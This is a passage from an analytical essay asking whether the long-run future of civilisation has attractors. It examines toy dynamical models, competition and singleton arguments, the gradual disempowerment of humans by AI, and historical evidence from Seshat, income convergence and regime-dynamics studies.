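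s(t+1) = s(t) + f(s(t)), with s = (p, c, a)

Here f is the rule of change. The possible resting points fall into a few groups.

| Outcome | Power (p) | Cooperation (c) | Technology (a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | irrelevant | irrelevant | 0 |
| Singleton | one value system holds everything | irrelevant | any level above 0 |
| Cooperative multipolar world | divided | 1 | any level above 0 |
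| Less cooperative multipolar world | divided | below 1 | any level above 0 |

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, and a multipolar world has several such powers. Some or all of the variables could also end up in a cycle. Baumann thinks technology is fairly unlikely to cycle, because it tends to advance except in a catastrophe, but he finds cycles in values more plausible.

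The grouping in the table is also a choice. Ten value systems would give ten different singletons and endlessly many ways of dividing power, so the table could have many more groups. It could also have fewer. Baumann regards a fully cooperative multipolar world as equivalent in many ways to a singleton with compromise values, and merging the two would leave three groups.

Because he does not specify f, the table lists possible attractors without showing which exist. Suppose there are two value systems and p is now the first one's share of power. If p grows by 0.1p(1 − p) in each step, it approaches 1 from any starting point above zero, and the only attractor is a singleton. If it grows by 0.1p(1 − p)(0.6 − p), it settles at 0.6 and power stays divided. If there are three value systems, and each gains share from one rival and loses it to the other, the shares can rise and fall in turn without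 settling. The three cases have much the same variables but different rules for how the shares change.

Baumann cautions that although an attractor draws a system in from many starting points, the world has only one, and it may not lie in any basin. The equation dx/dt = x³ − x, the equation from the first section with its signs reversed, shows how this can happen. Its attractor at 0 draws in every starting point between −1 and 1, but a system that starts at 1.1 grows without limit. Baumann's variables are bounded, so they could not do this, but they might keep changing without any pattern.

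The second caution comes from biology. The mix of plants and animals has not reached an equilibrium or a cycle in billions of years, which is a large counterexample to the idea that long drift must end in something stable. However, the comparison depends on the choice of variables, since nearly all organisms still use the same genetic code. Baumann allows that some features of civilisation might similarly converge while others do not.

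### States that hold the world without drawing it in

A persistent state, as the first section explained, only has to keep the world in it once the world is there. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill use such states to explain how people today could affect the distant future. This requires at least two persistent states that differ significantly in value. The world must not be in any of them yet, but might settle into one in the foreseeable future, and someone must be able to change the odds of it ending up in one rather than another.

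Greaves and MacAskill still used the term "attractor states" in their 2019 draft, and one of their examples was a world government. It would have no rival states to defeat it, and modern surveillance could prevent revolts. These are reasons to expect a world government to last if one forms, but not to expect one to form. When Greaves and MacAskill later dropped the word "attractor", they gave up any suggestion that such an outcome is likely.

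The 2021 paper also requires only a long expected stay in the state, whereas the draft required that the world *tends* to remain there. Because an expected stay is an average, a small chance of an enormous duration can dominate it. A world order with a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and a 99% chance of collapsing within a decade has an initial expected duration of about ten million years, but it would be hard to say that the world tends to remain in it.

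The leading example in Greaves and MacAskill's 2021 paper fits the paper's recipe only loosely. They treat both human extinction and the continued existence of humanity as persistent states. The world is always in one of these two states, and is now in the second, but the recipe requires it to be in neither. Their argument still holds, because keeping the world in a good persistent state has lasting effects, just as steering it into one does. The example also shows how broad a persistent state can be. The continued existence of humanity includes Bostrom's recurrent collapse, his plateau and, because Greaves and MacAskill count humanity's descendants as human, his posthumanity.

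To show that the long-run future has attractors, someone therefore has to identify a force that draws different trajectories together.

### Competition

The usual candidate is competition. One version, which the political scientist Allan Dafoe calls military–economic adaptationism, holds that military and economic rivalry limits how technologies and societies can develop together. Dafoe uses it to defend a moderate form of technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology. In his account, determinists and their critics can both be right, depending on the scale. For instance, a single country can refuse a weapon, but over centuries the countries that refuse it may lose to those that adopt it.

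*Institutional selection in international relations* (Spruyt, 1994) gives a historical case. Sovereign territorial states brought order to their economies, partly by standardising weights and measures, which increased their capacity to wage war. They therefore had an advantage over other ways of organising political life.

How strongly competition pulls depends on the size of the advantage and on how long it lasts. Let p be the share of the world's population that lives under one form of government, and let s be that form's advantage in yearly growth. Then

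dp/dt = sp(1 − p)

and p takes 9.2/s years to climb from 1% to 99%. With an advantage of 1% a year this is about 920 years, and with 0.1% it is 9,200. If a new technology hands the advantage to a different form of government before then, the world changes course without having settled. Competition therefore explains convergence on things that stay useful for a very long time. It says little about features that make no difference to growth or war.

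Competition may also favour institutions that people would not choose. Morgan MacInnes presented joint work with Dafoe on this danger at a July 2025 workshop on what might follow artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most mental work as well as people can). Schaeffer (2025) summarises the argument in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. A society's institutions affect both its members' welfare and its competitive performance, so competition selects among institutions. A technology that seems harmless can then reduce welfare by giving an advantage to institutions that restrict welfare. Schaeffer could not tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The conclusion is less obvious than the premises, which are close to platitudes, but it applies only under "sufficiently competitive conditions", and Schaeffer doesn't record how much competition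 is sufficient.

Liam Patell, the next speaker, disagreed. According to *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes*, he used evolutionary game theory to argue that if there are only two states, an equilibrium exists in which citizens keep their welfare. This is enough to refute the claim that competition must always reduce welfare. But the result covers only two states, and an equilibrium can exist even if few starting points lead to it.

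In a talk at the same workshop, Joe Carlsmith asked whether anyone can compete with "locusts", agents that want to turn all resources into more copies of themselves as fast as possible. Even a small difference in growth rates compounds. If the locusts grow by 3% a year and a society that spends a little on other things grows by 2.7%, the locusts' size relative to the society increases by a factor of about 18 in a thousand years. The slower society still becomes far richer than it was, and is in danger only if the locusts can take what it has or claim the resources it needs.

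Carlsmith considered two ways to avoid this. Competitors could agree to limit the race, though according to Schaeffer's notes the chances of this are unclear. Alternatively, agents with good values could copy whatever strategy works for the others and so suffer no disadvantage, but this fails when good values forbid that strategy.

History also contains evidence against a single path. The essay *No True Scotland* collects cases of premodern societies developing surprisingly different technologies, and suggests that more branches of development are viable than people naively assume. It also asks whether these cases are relevant to the modern era. A defender of convergence can reply that many of these societies had little contact, so they were hardly competing. But if only a connected world converges, the evidence for convergence is thin, because there is no second connected world to compare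 ours with.

### A single power at the top

If competition has a final winner, it ends in a singleton. Bostrom, who introduced the term in this sense, says a singleton must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. His singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form one, which he thinks is more likely than not. He points to the growth of political units from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. Better surveillance and a decisive lead in AI could continue the trend, as could a catastrophe, since the League of Nations and the United Nations both followed world wars.

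In *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, Wendt (2003) argues that the world will inevitably form a world state, which he defines as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. This is a narrower concept than a singleton. In his account, individuals and groups struggle for recognition, and the lack of any authority above states makes weapons and wars increasingly destructive. These two pressures drive the world through five stages, each a response to the instabilities of the one before, until it reaches a stable end-state.

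Recent history fits a trend towards unity poorly. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because empires broke up. A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the trend concerns the highest level of organisation, which rose when states founded the United Nations. But the United Nations cannot stop a powerful member from defying it, so it falls far short of Bostrom's definition of a singleton. Extrapolating from it to a singleton assumes that some later organisation will gain that power, which is the point in doubt.

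That step depends on whether power makes it easier to gain more power. Suppose that two blocs divide the world and that p is the first one's share. If being ahead helps a bloc to grow, the rule might be

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

A start at 0.6 then leads to 1 and a start at 0.4 leads to 0, so the world ends with one ruler either way. If smaller powers instead join forces against whoever is ahead, the last bracket changes sign. Both starts then lead to 0.5, and the singleton is no longer an attractor. Bostrom's scenario of an AI lead belongs to the first case, because the leader uses its technology to stop others from catching up. He also mentions technologies, such as cryptography, that could make central control harder.

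Wendt's mechanism has a similar gap. Increasingly destructive weapons may push states to unite, but they may also deter separate states from fighting or destroy them before they unite. To show that a world state is inevitable, he would have to rule out both alternatives.

Even if the singleton hypothesis is true, very little follows from it about what the future would be like. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces could each be a singleton. These count as one outcome if the only variable is the number of powers at the top, but as several very different ones if the variables include freedom or welfare.

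### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe an attractor that the world could reach without anyone winning or planning it. Economies, states and cultures serve people today partly because people deliberately steer them, for instance by voting, but Kulveit and colleagues think the more important reason is that these systems cannot function without people. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them.

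If AI can do the same work better and more cheaply, firms and states depend less on people. Firms that insist on close human supervision lose business to firms that do not, and states face the same pressure from rival states. People who expect AI to take over a skill stop investing in it, which makes replacing them more attractive and speeds up the change. A government that relies on taxes from AI profits may come to resemble governments that rely on oil revenue, which have less need to respond to their citizens.

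In the milder result that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich but have little say over where the economy goes. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. The drift toward either result could become effectively irreversible.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the three systems can do harm as easily as it can keep them in check. States regulate markets, for example, but the tobacco industry used its money for decades to shape both policy and culture. Using one system to correct another can also overload the system doing the correcting. If the state distributes the wealth that AI produces, people will depend on the state just when it stops depending on them.

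Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that every feedback in this scenario makes matters worse and that society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Based on history, he expects conflict, movements and counter-movements. He thinks the mere expectation of powerful AI could set these off before the technology arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can cause a run on a healthy bank. He calls such a break a social singularity, which could slow AI, redirect it or split the world into regions that adopt it at different speeds.

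The objection is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues discuss strikes, protests and revolution. They argue that AI weakens all three, since it can replace strikers and help governments predict and suppress unrest. But Jedlička is right that they describe the forces of erosion in much more detail than the forces that might reverse it. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people would resist early enough for resistance to work.

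A small equation can include both sides. Let x be human influence over institutions, from 0 to 1. Automation erodes it at the rate ex. People have more reason to fight back the more influence they have lost, and more means to do so the more they have kept, so suppose that they restore it at the rate rx(1 − x):

dx/dt = rx(1 − x) − ex

If e is less than r, influence settles at 1 − e/r, which is 0.84 when e/r = 0.16. This level falls smoothly as erosion speeds up and rises again if erosion slows.

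Now suppose that resistance succeeds only if people have leverage in two places at once, for example over both employers and the government. Their means might then grow with x²:

dx/dt = rx²(1 − x) − ex

| e/r | Upper attractor | Basin boundary | Lower attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.21 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.26 | none | none | 0 |

Influence declines only moderately as e/r rises to 0.24, but beyond 0.25 the upper attractor disappears and influence falls to zero. Lowering e/r back to 0.16 does not restore influence that has already fallen below 0.2. Both equations include the resistance that Jedlička finds missing, but with moderate erosion only the second produces the trap that Kulveit and colleagues fear. The outcome therefore depends on how fast people's ability to resist declines as they lose influence, as well as on whether they resist.

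There is little evidence on that point, because past strikes and revolutions took place in societies that needed their people, and they cannot show what would happen in one that does not. The closest comparison Kulveit and colleagues offer is states funded by oil, which differ a good deal from one another. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that institutions that are already strong may survive when the state stops depending on taxpayers, though Norway still needs people for nearly everything else.

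### The search for good equilibria

The 2025 workshop took up this problem. Its announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, included the question of which positive equilibria, "if any", are stable. The four organisers, David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* with two others.

The speakers gave quite different answers. Richard Ngo expected future beings to differ enormously in power and intelligence, and proposed the relation between parent and child as a model for how they could live together. Beatrice Erkers presented two near-term scenarios. In one, coordination keeps AI systems as tools with limited ability to act on their own. In the other, technology develops in a decentralised way. Tianyi Qiu presented empirical work on a feedback loop that could keep a culture from changing, in which language models'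 output influences what people produce and so entrenches particular beliefs.

The talks did not produce an agreed list of stable outcomes, and MacInnes and Patell disagreed even about the effect of competition on welfare. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Duvenaud, one of the organisers, gives his own view that nobody has yet proposed an especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected after AGI. The organisers write in their summary that it is "not obvious we're doomed", and describe the best available plan as asking AI what to do and hoping that property rights hold.

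Duvenaud also regrets not having pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. Precision would have helped, because no one can identify the basin of an equilibrium such as a good relation between unequal beings without specifying which variables describe it and how they change. The announcement of the third workshop, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, scheduled for May 2026, still included the question of what good stable states people might hope to reach.

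## Do past societies settle into a few types?

History is the only evidence on whether real societies converge on a few stable conditions. Researchers have coded data on hundreds of past societies, which often form clusters with few cases in between. But a cluster isn't necessarily a basin of attraction, because many societies can be in similar conditions without being drawn toward them.

Suppose every society develops along a scale from 0 to 10 and never turns back. It gains one point per century up to 4, four points per century between 4 and 6, and one point per century after that. A historian who records each society once a century gets about four records from the lowest stretch, half a record from the middle and four from the top. The data have two clusters, although no society settles in the lower one. Conversely, if every society in the sample started in the same basin, the data might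 have one cluster even though a second attractor existed.

A researcher has to follow societies over time to find basins. Societies outside a cluster should move towards it, and those that a war or an epidemic has pushed slightly out should return. If there are two basins, societies that start in similar conditions but on opposite sides of the boundary should end up far apart. This last sign is the hardest to interpret because the societies may have differed from the start in something nobody measured.

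### Ten thousand years on one scale

The best-known data of this kind come from Seshat: Global History Databank. Turchin, Currie and colleagues (2018) used it to ask whether societies differ along one dimension or several, in *Quantitative historical analysis uncovers a single dimension of complexity*. They divided the world into ten regions and chose three areas in each, one where centralised societies had appeared early, one late and one in between. They coded the polity (an independent political unit, from a village to an empire) that occupied each area in every century with enough information. The records run from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE.

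Turchin and colleagues coded 51 variables and combined them into nine characteristics (population, territory, size of the largest town, levels of hierarchy, government, infrastructure, writing, types of text, and money). All nine rise and fall together, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.88, and a single principal component accounts for 77.2% of the variance. They also tried to predict each characteristic in one region from relationships found in the other regions. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the median accuracy ranged from 0.08 in Southeast Asia to 0.91 in North America.

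Large societies therefore tended to have writing, officials and money on every continent. This shows which features occur together, but a component can summarise most of the variance without governing how societies change. The figure of 77% is also doubtful. Shin, Price and colleagues (2020), in *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution*, point out that its usual interpretation assumes a single cluster, whereas the Seshat polities form two. Much of the 77% comes from the gap between these clusters. The largest component accounts for only about 56% of the variance within one cluster and between 40% and 52% within the other, according to the paper's supplementary information.

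Shin and colleagues also looked at the second component, which accounts for just 6% of the variance but reveals an order of development. Polities at first grow mainly in population and territory. Past a certain size (the Scale Threshold), writing, texts and money develop faster than size does. Past a second threshold, the Information Threshold, polities again develop mainly in size. The Kansai region of Japan was just short of the second threshold in 400 CE and had crossed it by 500. By 600 it had a palace, a national treasury and a Chinese-style script, and its dominant clan controlled much more land.

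Few of the American societies in the sample crossed even the first threshold. Shin and colleagues suspect that the lack of animals able to carry riders or heavy loads kept these societies small and so reduced their need for writing. Cuzco under the Inca is the exception. It had llamas and developed a recording system of knotted cords. The sample leaves out the Maya, the Aztecs and Teotihuacan, so it is weak evidence about the Americas as a whole.

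These thresholds constrain how societies develop, but they don't imply that there are several long-run outcomes. If size and record-keeping depend on each other in this way, societies anywhere would pass through similar stages, whether or not they tended to stay in any of them.

### Do the two clusters attract?

Shin and colleagues tested whether the clusters could arise without two basins. They divided the main component into ten bands and counted how often areas moved from one band to another over 500 years. They then simulated each area from its earliest recorded date and band, moving it between bands at random according to those frequencies. The simulated data had two clusters much like the real ones. The lower cluster shrank considerably when the simulated areas started evenly spread across the bands, so it exists at least partly because most areas were small and simple when their records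 began.

Their supplement concludes that there is "no evidence" of more than one basin. In the simulation, a society can eventually get from any band to any other, so its starting point makes no difference in the very long run. The simulation shows that two basins aren't needed to explain the clusters, but it doesn't show that there is only one. Suppose a society can be in either of two conditions, with a 1% chance per century of switching to the other. Over a long enough time, it would spend half its history in each, wherever it began. But the average stay would be 10,000 years, so over any period that historians can study, the two conditions would look like separate basins.

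Miranda and Freeman (2020), in *The two types of society*, come closer to finding attractors. They sorted 271 polities from a corrected version of Seshat and found that two large groups fit about as well as five smaller ones. The middle cluster of the five seems to be transitional, since societies stay there for 200 to 500 years but can stay in the other four for millennia. Most societies leave the lower of the two large groups and never return. Most that enter the upper group remain there, and those that leave tend to come back. For example, the area around Rome fell from the most complex cluster to the next one down after the empire collapsed, but it did not go back to scattered villages.

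The lower group isn't an attractor by the test of movement, because societies leave it for good. The upper group might be one. Miranda and Freeman offer attractors only as a hypothesis, and their evidence that the groups are distinct is weaker than it looks. They measured how well each polity fits its own group compared with the next best, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average was 0.18, and only 3.9% of 540 random datasets scored higher. But they drew every variable in those datasets independently, which removes the correlations that Turchin and colleagues found. Points spread evenly along a line and split at the middle score about 0.63, although they form no clusters. A smooth range of societies from simple to complex could therefore also score higher than the random data.

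Societies might also gather at the upper end for other reasons. Seshat's variables suit premodern states, so once a society has coins, courts and a written literature, its score has little room to rise. Shin and colleagues simulated this ceiling effect and found that it would put the peak at the very top of the scale, higher than the real one, so it is probably not the whole explanation. Societies may also tend to become more complex over time. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, a 2021 review, notes that societies sometimes become smaller and simpler, but that increases in complexity appear to be more common.

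Fitting a rule of change to the data gives a similar result. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (Bae, Shimao and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average direction in which societies move from each condition and how much they vary around it. In 25 Seshat areas between 3800 BCE and 1800 CE, societies tended to grow larger and process information better. Variation was greatest among small societies and lower among large, well-organised ones. Societies thus became more alike as they grew, which is compatible with either one attractor at the upper end or no attractor and a shared direction of change.

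### How good are the data?

Coding a society from archaeological remains involves many judgements. For example, Seshat's coders can mark a feature as "inferred present", which Miranda and Freeman, who also corrected typing errors in the database, enter as 0.9. Many values are missing, especially for early societies, and programs have to estimate them. Turchin and colleagues produced 20 versions of the data, each with different plausible values. Shin and colleagues found that a polity varies much less between these versions than polities differ from each other, so the uncertainty measured this way doesn't create the clusters.

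The method for filling in missing data has more effect on the size of the main component. Miranda and Freeman could not fully reproduce the original method, and with their own the component accounts for 68% of the variance instead of 77%. Their program predicts each missing value from known data on the same society and others, so the filled-in values tend to follow patterns already in the data. To limit this problem, they sorted only polities with at least three quarters of the 51 variables coded.

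The sample is also smaller than it seems. Turchin and colleagues write of 414 societies, but Shin and colleagues count 285 polities in the same data, because a polity that lasted for several centuries has several records. Iceland has four records, and three of them describe the same Commonwealth. Different polities aren't independent either, since neighbours conquer one another and borrow each other's scripts and coins. If a society's score stays the same for three centuries, the society may have been stable, or the coders may have had only one description to use for all three centuries.

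The studies confirm one another less than their number suggests. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of quantitative history, found eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which use the Seshat database. Miranda and Freeman do find two large groups and several smaller ones, as the archaeologist Peter Peregrine did using a separate database. This agreement makes it less likely that Seshat's coders created the pattern, but it cannot show that the pattern would recur if history ran again.

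### The twin peaks of national income

Economists once had better evidence for two basins than historians have now. In 1996, Danny Quah described the world's countries as dividing into a rich group and a poor group, with fewer and fewer in between, and called the pattern "twin peaks". His analysis tracked how countries moved through the income distribution over time.

A small calculation shows how such an analysis works and where it can fail. Suppose that in each decade 10% of poor countries reach the middle, 20% of middle-income countries become rich, another 20% become poor, and 10% of rich countries fall back to the middle. If these rates continue, the distribution approaches 40% poor, 20% middle and 40% rich. Now suppose that 20% of poor countries move up each decade and only 10% of middle-income countries become poor, while the other rates stay the same. The long-run distribution becomes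 14% poor, 29% middle and 57% rich, and the lower peak disappears. Both extrapolations are correct, but each depends on the rates of one period continuing.

In *Converging to Convergence* (2021), Kremer, Willis and You note that tests in the 1990s found little sign of poor countries catching up, which helped inspire models of poverty traps. With 25 more years of data, they found a trend towards convergence since 1990 and actual convergence since 2000, as growth sped up in poor countries and slowed in the richest. *The new era of unconditional convergence* (2021), by Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian, also reported that poorer countries were catching up.

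Kremer and colleagues link the change to policies and institutions, which became more alike across countries. The policies and institutions that earlier studies had associated with growth also became much weaker predictors of it, apart from basic factors such as investment and education. In attractor terms, quantities that economists had treated as fixed parameters were changing, and the two peaks depended on their values.

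In *Converging to Converge?*, a 2021 comment, Acemoglu and Molina argue that the finding that countries are heading for one common level of income depends on leaving out country fixed effects, which allow for lasting differences between countries. Including them tests whether each country returns to its own normal level of income, which a poor country can do while staying poor. But if permanent differences between countries lead them to different levels of income, that would not be evidence of two basins, because the countries would be following different rules.

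Another comment, *Growing Pains?*, points out that inequality within countries rose while countries converged. Peaks in the distribution of nations can therefore change in a different direction from peaks in the distribution of people. Some countries may also still be in poverty traps, because an average trend doesn't describe every case. Decades of data on movement and a body of theory had supported an apparent pair of basins, but that support was lost within a generation.

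### Democracy and autocracy

The best-documented case is political regimes, for which the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) has yearly ratings by country experts. Wiesner, Bien and Wilson (2024), in *The principal components of electoral regimes*, analysed 12,296 country-years from 1900 to 2021. Two components account for almost 80% of the variance in the variables on elections and civil liberties. The larger component measures how democratic a country is. The smaller contrasts well-run elections with civil liberties, and separates autocracies that hold tightly controlled elections, such as Cuba and Vietnam, from countries where people are freer but elections are disorderly. More freedom tends to come without better elections in the less democratic half of the range, while the two improve together in the more democratic half.

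Pirker-Díaz, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling 20th-century political regime dynamics using the physics of diffusion*, then measured how countries move. They used a method that allows for curved patterns and found that the country-years lie close to a single bent line, with controlled electoral autocracies at one end and democracies at the other. For countries in each neighbourhood, they fitted the average squared change after t years to the formula Kt^α, where K measures the size of the changes and α measures how they build up over time. If α is 1, as in a random walk, the average squared change is 3 times as large after three years as after one. It is 1.7 times as large if α is 0.5, and 5.2 times as large if α is 1.5.

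Full democracies have a low α and a low K, so they change little and usually gradually. Electoral autocracies also have a low α but a high K, so they can stay the same for decades and then change abruptly, as Albania did in 1991. Regimes in between mostly wander as in a random walk, and all countries in armed conflict fall in this middle region. The 2025 version of the study, *Scaling laws of political regime dynamics*, still separates slow-moving regimes (democracies and stable autocracies) from wandering hybrids and from fast-moving autocracies that are breaking down.

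Countries near an attractor should move slowly, but slow movement alone does not show that they would return after a disturbance. Pirker-Díaz and colleagues fitted α over only three years and treated countries as independent, although the fall of communism changed many regimes at once. The ratings may also exaggerate the stability of democracies. Experts choose from scales with a highest category, so a country at the top on every question can only stay there or move down.

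In *Critical dynamics govern the evolution of political regimes*, Uhlig, Pirker-Díaz and colleagues (2026) examined how long countries remain near one position on the map of the two components. They found that the positions where countries stay for a long time are not always the same.

| Period | Democracies | Hybrid regimes | Autocratic extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1930 | long stays | long stays, as in monarchies and colonies | no clear stable zone |
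| 1930–1960 | fairly long stays | stability fading | slightly longer stays |
| 1960–1990 | long stays | short stays | up to twice as long as before |
| 1990–2020 | long stays, but reduced | short stays | long stays, but reduced |

Only the democratic zone is stable throughout. Hybrid regimes were stable only while empires and monarchies were common, so which conditions are stable depends on the period. The apparent weakening of stability after 1990 is less certain, because Uhlig and colleagues leave out any stay that had not ended when the data did. A stay counted from 2015 can enter the average only if it ended by 2021, which shortens the averages for recent years. The same rule also leaves out countries that never moved away, which are the best candidates for being at an attractor.

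A country can also keep the same regime for a long time without any attractor. Uhlig and colleagues find that the chance of a regime lasting longer than t years is roughly 1/t. A regime that has lasted 10 years then has an even chance of lasting 10 more, and one that has lasted 50 has an even chance of lasting another 50. They simulated countries that wait for times drawn from this distribution and then jump at random. These countries spread out much as 108 real ones did between 1990 and 2020, although nothing in the simulation pulls them towards democracy or autocracy. The comparison measures how far countries move but not where they go, so the match does not rule out attractors.

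A second analysis by Bae and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on where countries go. It covers democracy, economic inequality and income per person in 148 countries between 1992 and 2022. At low and middle incomes, countries tend to move towards one range of values, with moderate democracy and fairly high inequality. At high incomes there are two such ranges, one more democratic and one less, and countries between them vary widely. If these ranges are attractors, income acts as a control parameter that determines whether there are one or two.

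This finding is tentative, though it meets more of the test than any other in this literature because it concerns movement and includes diverging outcomes. Bae and colleagues draw the two regions for fixed levels of income, but real incomes change, so a resting point at a fixed income may not be one when income changes too. They also assume that all countries follow the same rule. Rich autocracies are few and several depend on oil, so oil may explain their politics better than their starting point does. The result is also hard to reconcile with the V-Dem studies, in which countries in the middle wander, unless the pull towards moderate democracy exists only at lower incomes or only since the Cold War.

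A little evidence exists on whether countries return to their expected course after a shock. Bae and colleagues look for years in which a country departs sharply from that course and check whether it is back at the next observation. The most democratic countries had partly returned a year after the Covid-19 pandemic began, but not a year after the financial crisis of 2009. One year is too short to distinguish a delayed return from a lasting change.

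Democracy thus behaves somewhat like an attractor, particularly in rich countries, though recent declines in Hungary, Poland and the United States show that countries can drift out of it. The evidence that autocracy is an attractor is weaker and applies only to the period since the middle of the twentieth century. These studies can't test Acemoglu and Robinson's model of weak, despotic and inclusive states, since their variables barely measure state power.

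### Conditions without precedent

The historical record is therefore compatible with a few basins, but it supports them only for particular periods and particular features of society. Over the long run of premodern history, it fits a common direction of change at least as well. Even a firm finding about past basins would apply mainly to the conditions past societies were in, because historical data can show how societies change only under conditions that some society has experienced.

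Two equations show how much this matters:

dx/dt = x(1 − x)

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(1 − x/3)

Under both equations, a system that starts anywhere between 0 and 1 moves to 1. The speeds differ by at most a third in that range, and noisy data could easily hide the difference. But the second equation has a basin boundary at 3, so a system that starts at 4 grows without limit under it, while under the first equation it falls back to 1. Researchers could not locate that boundary from any number of observations between 0 and 1 unless they already knew the form of the equation.

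The Seshat data used in these studies mostly stop before industrialisation, so they leave out the largest change in how societies live since farming. Combinations of traits that are missing from the data are also hard to interpret. Shin and colleagues found no small societies with sophisticated information processing and suggested that such societies may be impossible. Today Nauru, an independent state of about 12,000 people, has written laws, a treasury and the internet. It can have them because much larger societies developed them first, so the combination was impossible only in a world without those larger societies.

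A future shaped by new technologies would differ from the record in the same way. It would also have no other societies around it, unlike every society in these databases. When Rome's empire fell, its neighbours and successors continued to use writing, coinage and law, which may be why the region did not decline further. A single global civilisation would have no neighbours to help it recover, so the returns recorded in Seshat are poor evidence of what would happen after its collapse.

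## Does a larger basin mean a more probable future?

We can't tell from the historical record which futures are likely, and the Polycrisis Core Model's team comes close to using the sizes of the model's basins instead. Homer-Dixon and colleagues call their stable scenarios the world's "most probable futures". In *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5*, Homer-Dixon (2025) writes that the three main outcomes "could persist and are thus probable", and compares the largest to a black hole. By August 2026 he called the attractors "plausible", but he still concluded that "most of humanity's likely futures are bad".

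Persistence alone does not make an outcome probable. If a system leaves every unstable condition, it must eventually reach some attractor, but this does not show how probable each attractor is. For example, Schweizer and colleagues found a poverty trap that was stable, yet under the global rule no other scenario led to it. Basin size at least differs between attractors, so it is a more promising basis for a probability.

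### Measuring a basin by random sampling

Models with many variables rarely have a formula for their basins. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, proposed estimating basin share by sampling, and called the result basin stability. The analyst draws N starting points at random from a chosen region of the state space, runs the model from each until its destination is clear, and counts the M runs that reach the attractor. M/N is then an estimate of the basin share, p, with a standard error of

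√(p(1 − p)/N)

With 500 starting points and a share of 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points. The number of variables makes no difference, as Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, point out, because the method measures only how much of the region belongs to the basin and ignores its shape. Small basins need more points. For a share of 1.7%, like that of the Hope attractor, 500 points give an error about a third as large as the share itself, and 10,000 points bring this down to 8%. (The Polycrisis team avoids sampling error by running every scenario.)

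Menck and colleagues interpret the share as the chance that a system returns to an attractor after a random push, which may be large. They illustrate this with a simple model of the Amazon. Let C be the fraction of an area that forest covers. Then

dC/dt = rC(1 − C) − mC if C is above a critical value

dC/dt = −mC if C is below it

If r = 1 and m = 0.2, the forest settles at C = 0.8. With a critical value of 0.2, 80% of the starting points between 0 and 1 lead there. If a drier climate raises the critical value to 0.7, only 30% do. The forest recovers from small disturbances at the same speed in both cases, so timing those recoveries would not reveal that the basin had shrunk.

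The 30% is the chance of recovery only if the push is equally likely to leave C anywhere between 0 and 1. Menck and colleagues note that basin stability contains no information about which disturbances a system will face, and suggest combining it with a distribution in which some disturbances are more likely than others.

### Equal weights for what?

More starting points reduce the sampling error, but they only bring the estimate closer to the share under the weighting the analyst chose. As the first section showed, that share changes if the analyst samples a different range. It can also change if the range stays the same but the variable is different.

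The system dx/dt = x − x³ has attractors at x = −1 and x = +1. If starting points are spread evenly from x = −2 to x = 2, 50% of them lead to each attractor. The same system can be described by y = (x + 2)², which runs from 0 to 16. The attractors are then at y = 1 and y = 9, and the basin boundary is at y = 4. If starting points are spread evenly in y, the shares are 4/16 = 25% and 12/16 = 75%. The trajectories are the same, but the shares differ because an even spread in y puts more starting points near x = 2 than near x = −2.

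Researchers face this choice with real quantities, such as world output. Suppose that a basin boundary lies at $100 trillion a year, and that output could be anywhere from $10 trillion to $1,000 trillion. If the analyst spreads starting points evenly in dollars, 9% of them are below the boundary, compared with 50% if the analyst uses a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same. Economists use both scales. The principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them, can't determine which scale to use because it applies equally well to both.

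Lists of discrete states have the same problem, because an analyst can change a basin's share by splitting a state in two, without changing any judgement about causes. In the 12-scenario example of cross-impact balance analysis, the basin of (A, A, C) contains 5 scenarios under the local rule, a share of 42%. If the analyst splits state A of descriptor 3 into two states with identical scores, there are 16 scenarios and the share falls to 5/16, or 31%. Splitting state C instead raises the share to 8/16, or 50%, if the two copies of the attractor count as one.

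The conflict descriptor in the Polycrisis Core Model has one state for low violence and four for different kinds of violence. If every scenario counts equally, 80% of them are therefore violent before any causal judgements are applied. Splitting low violence into armed peace and disarmament would lower this to 67%. Succession then moves many scenarios to other states, so the effect of how the states are divided on the final basins is hard to predict, but nothing in the method makes it zero.

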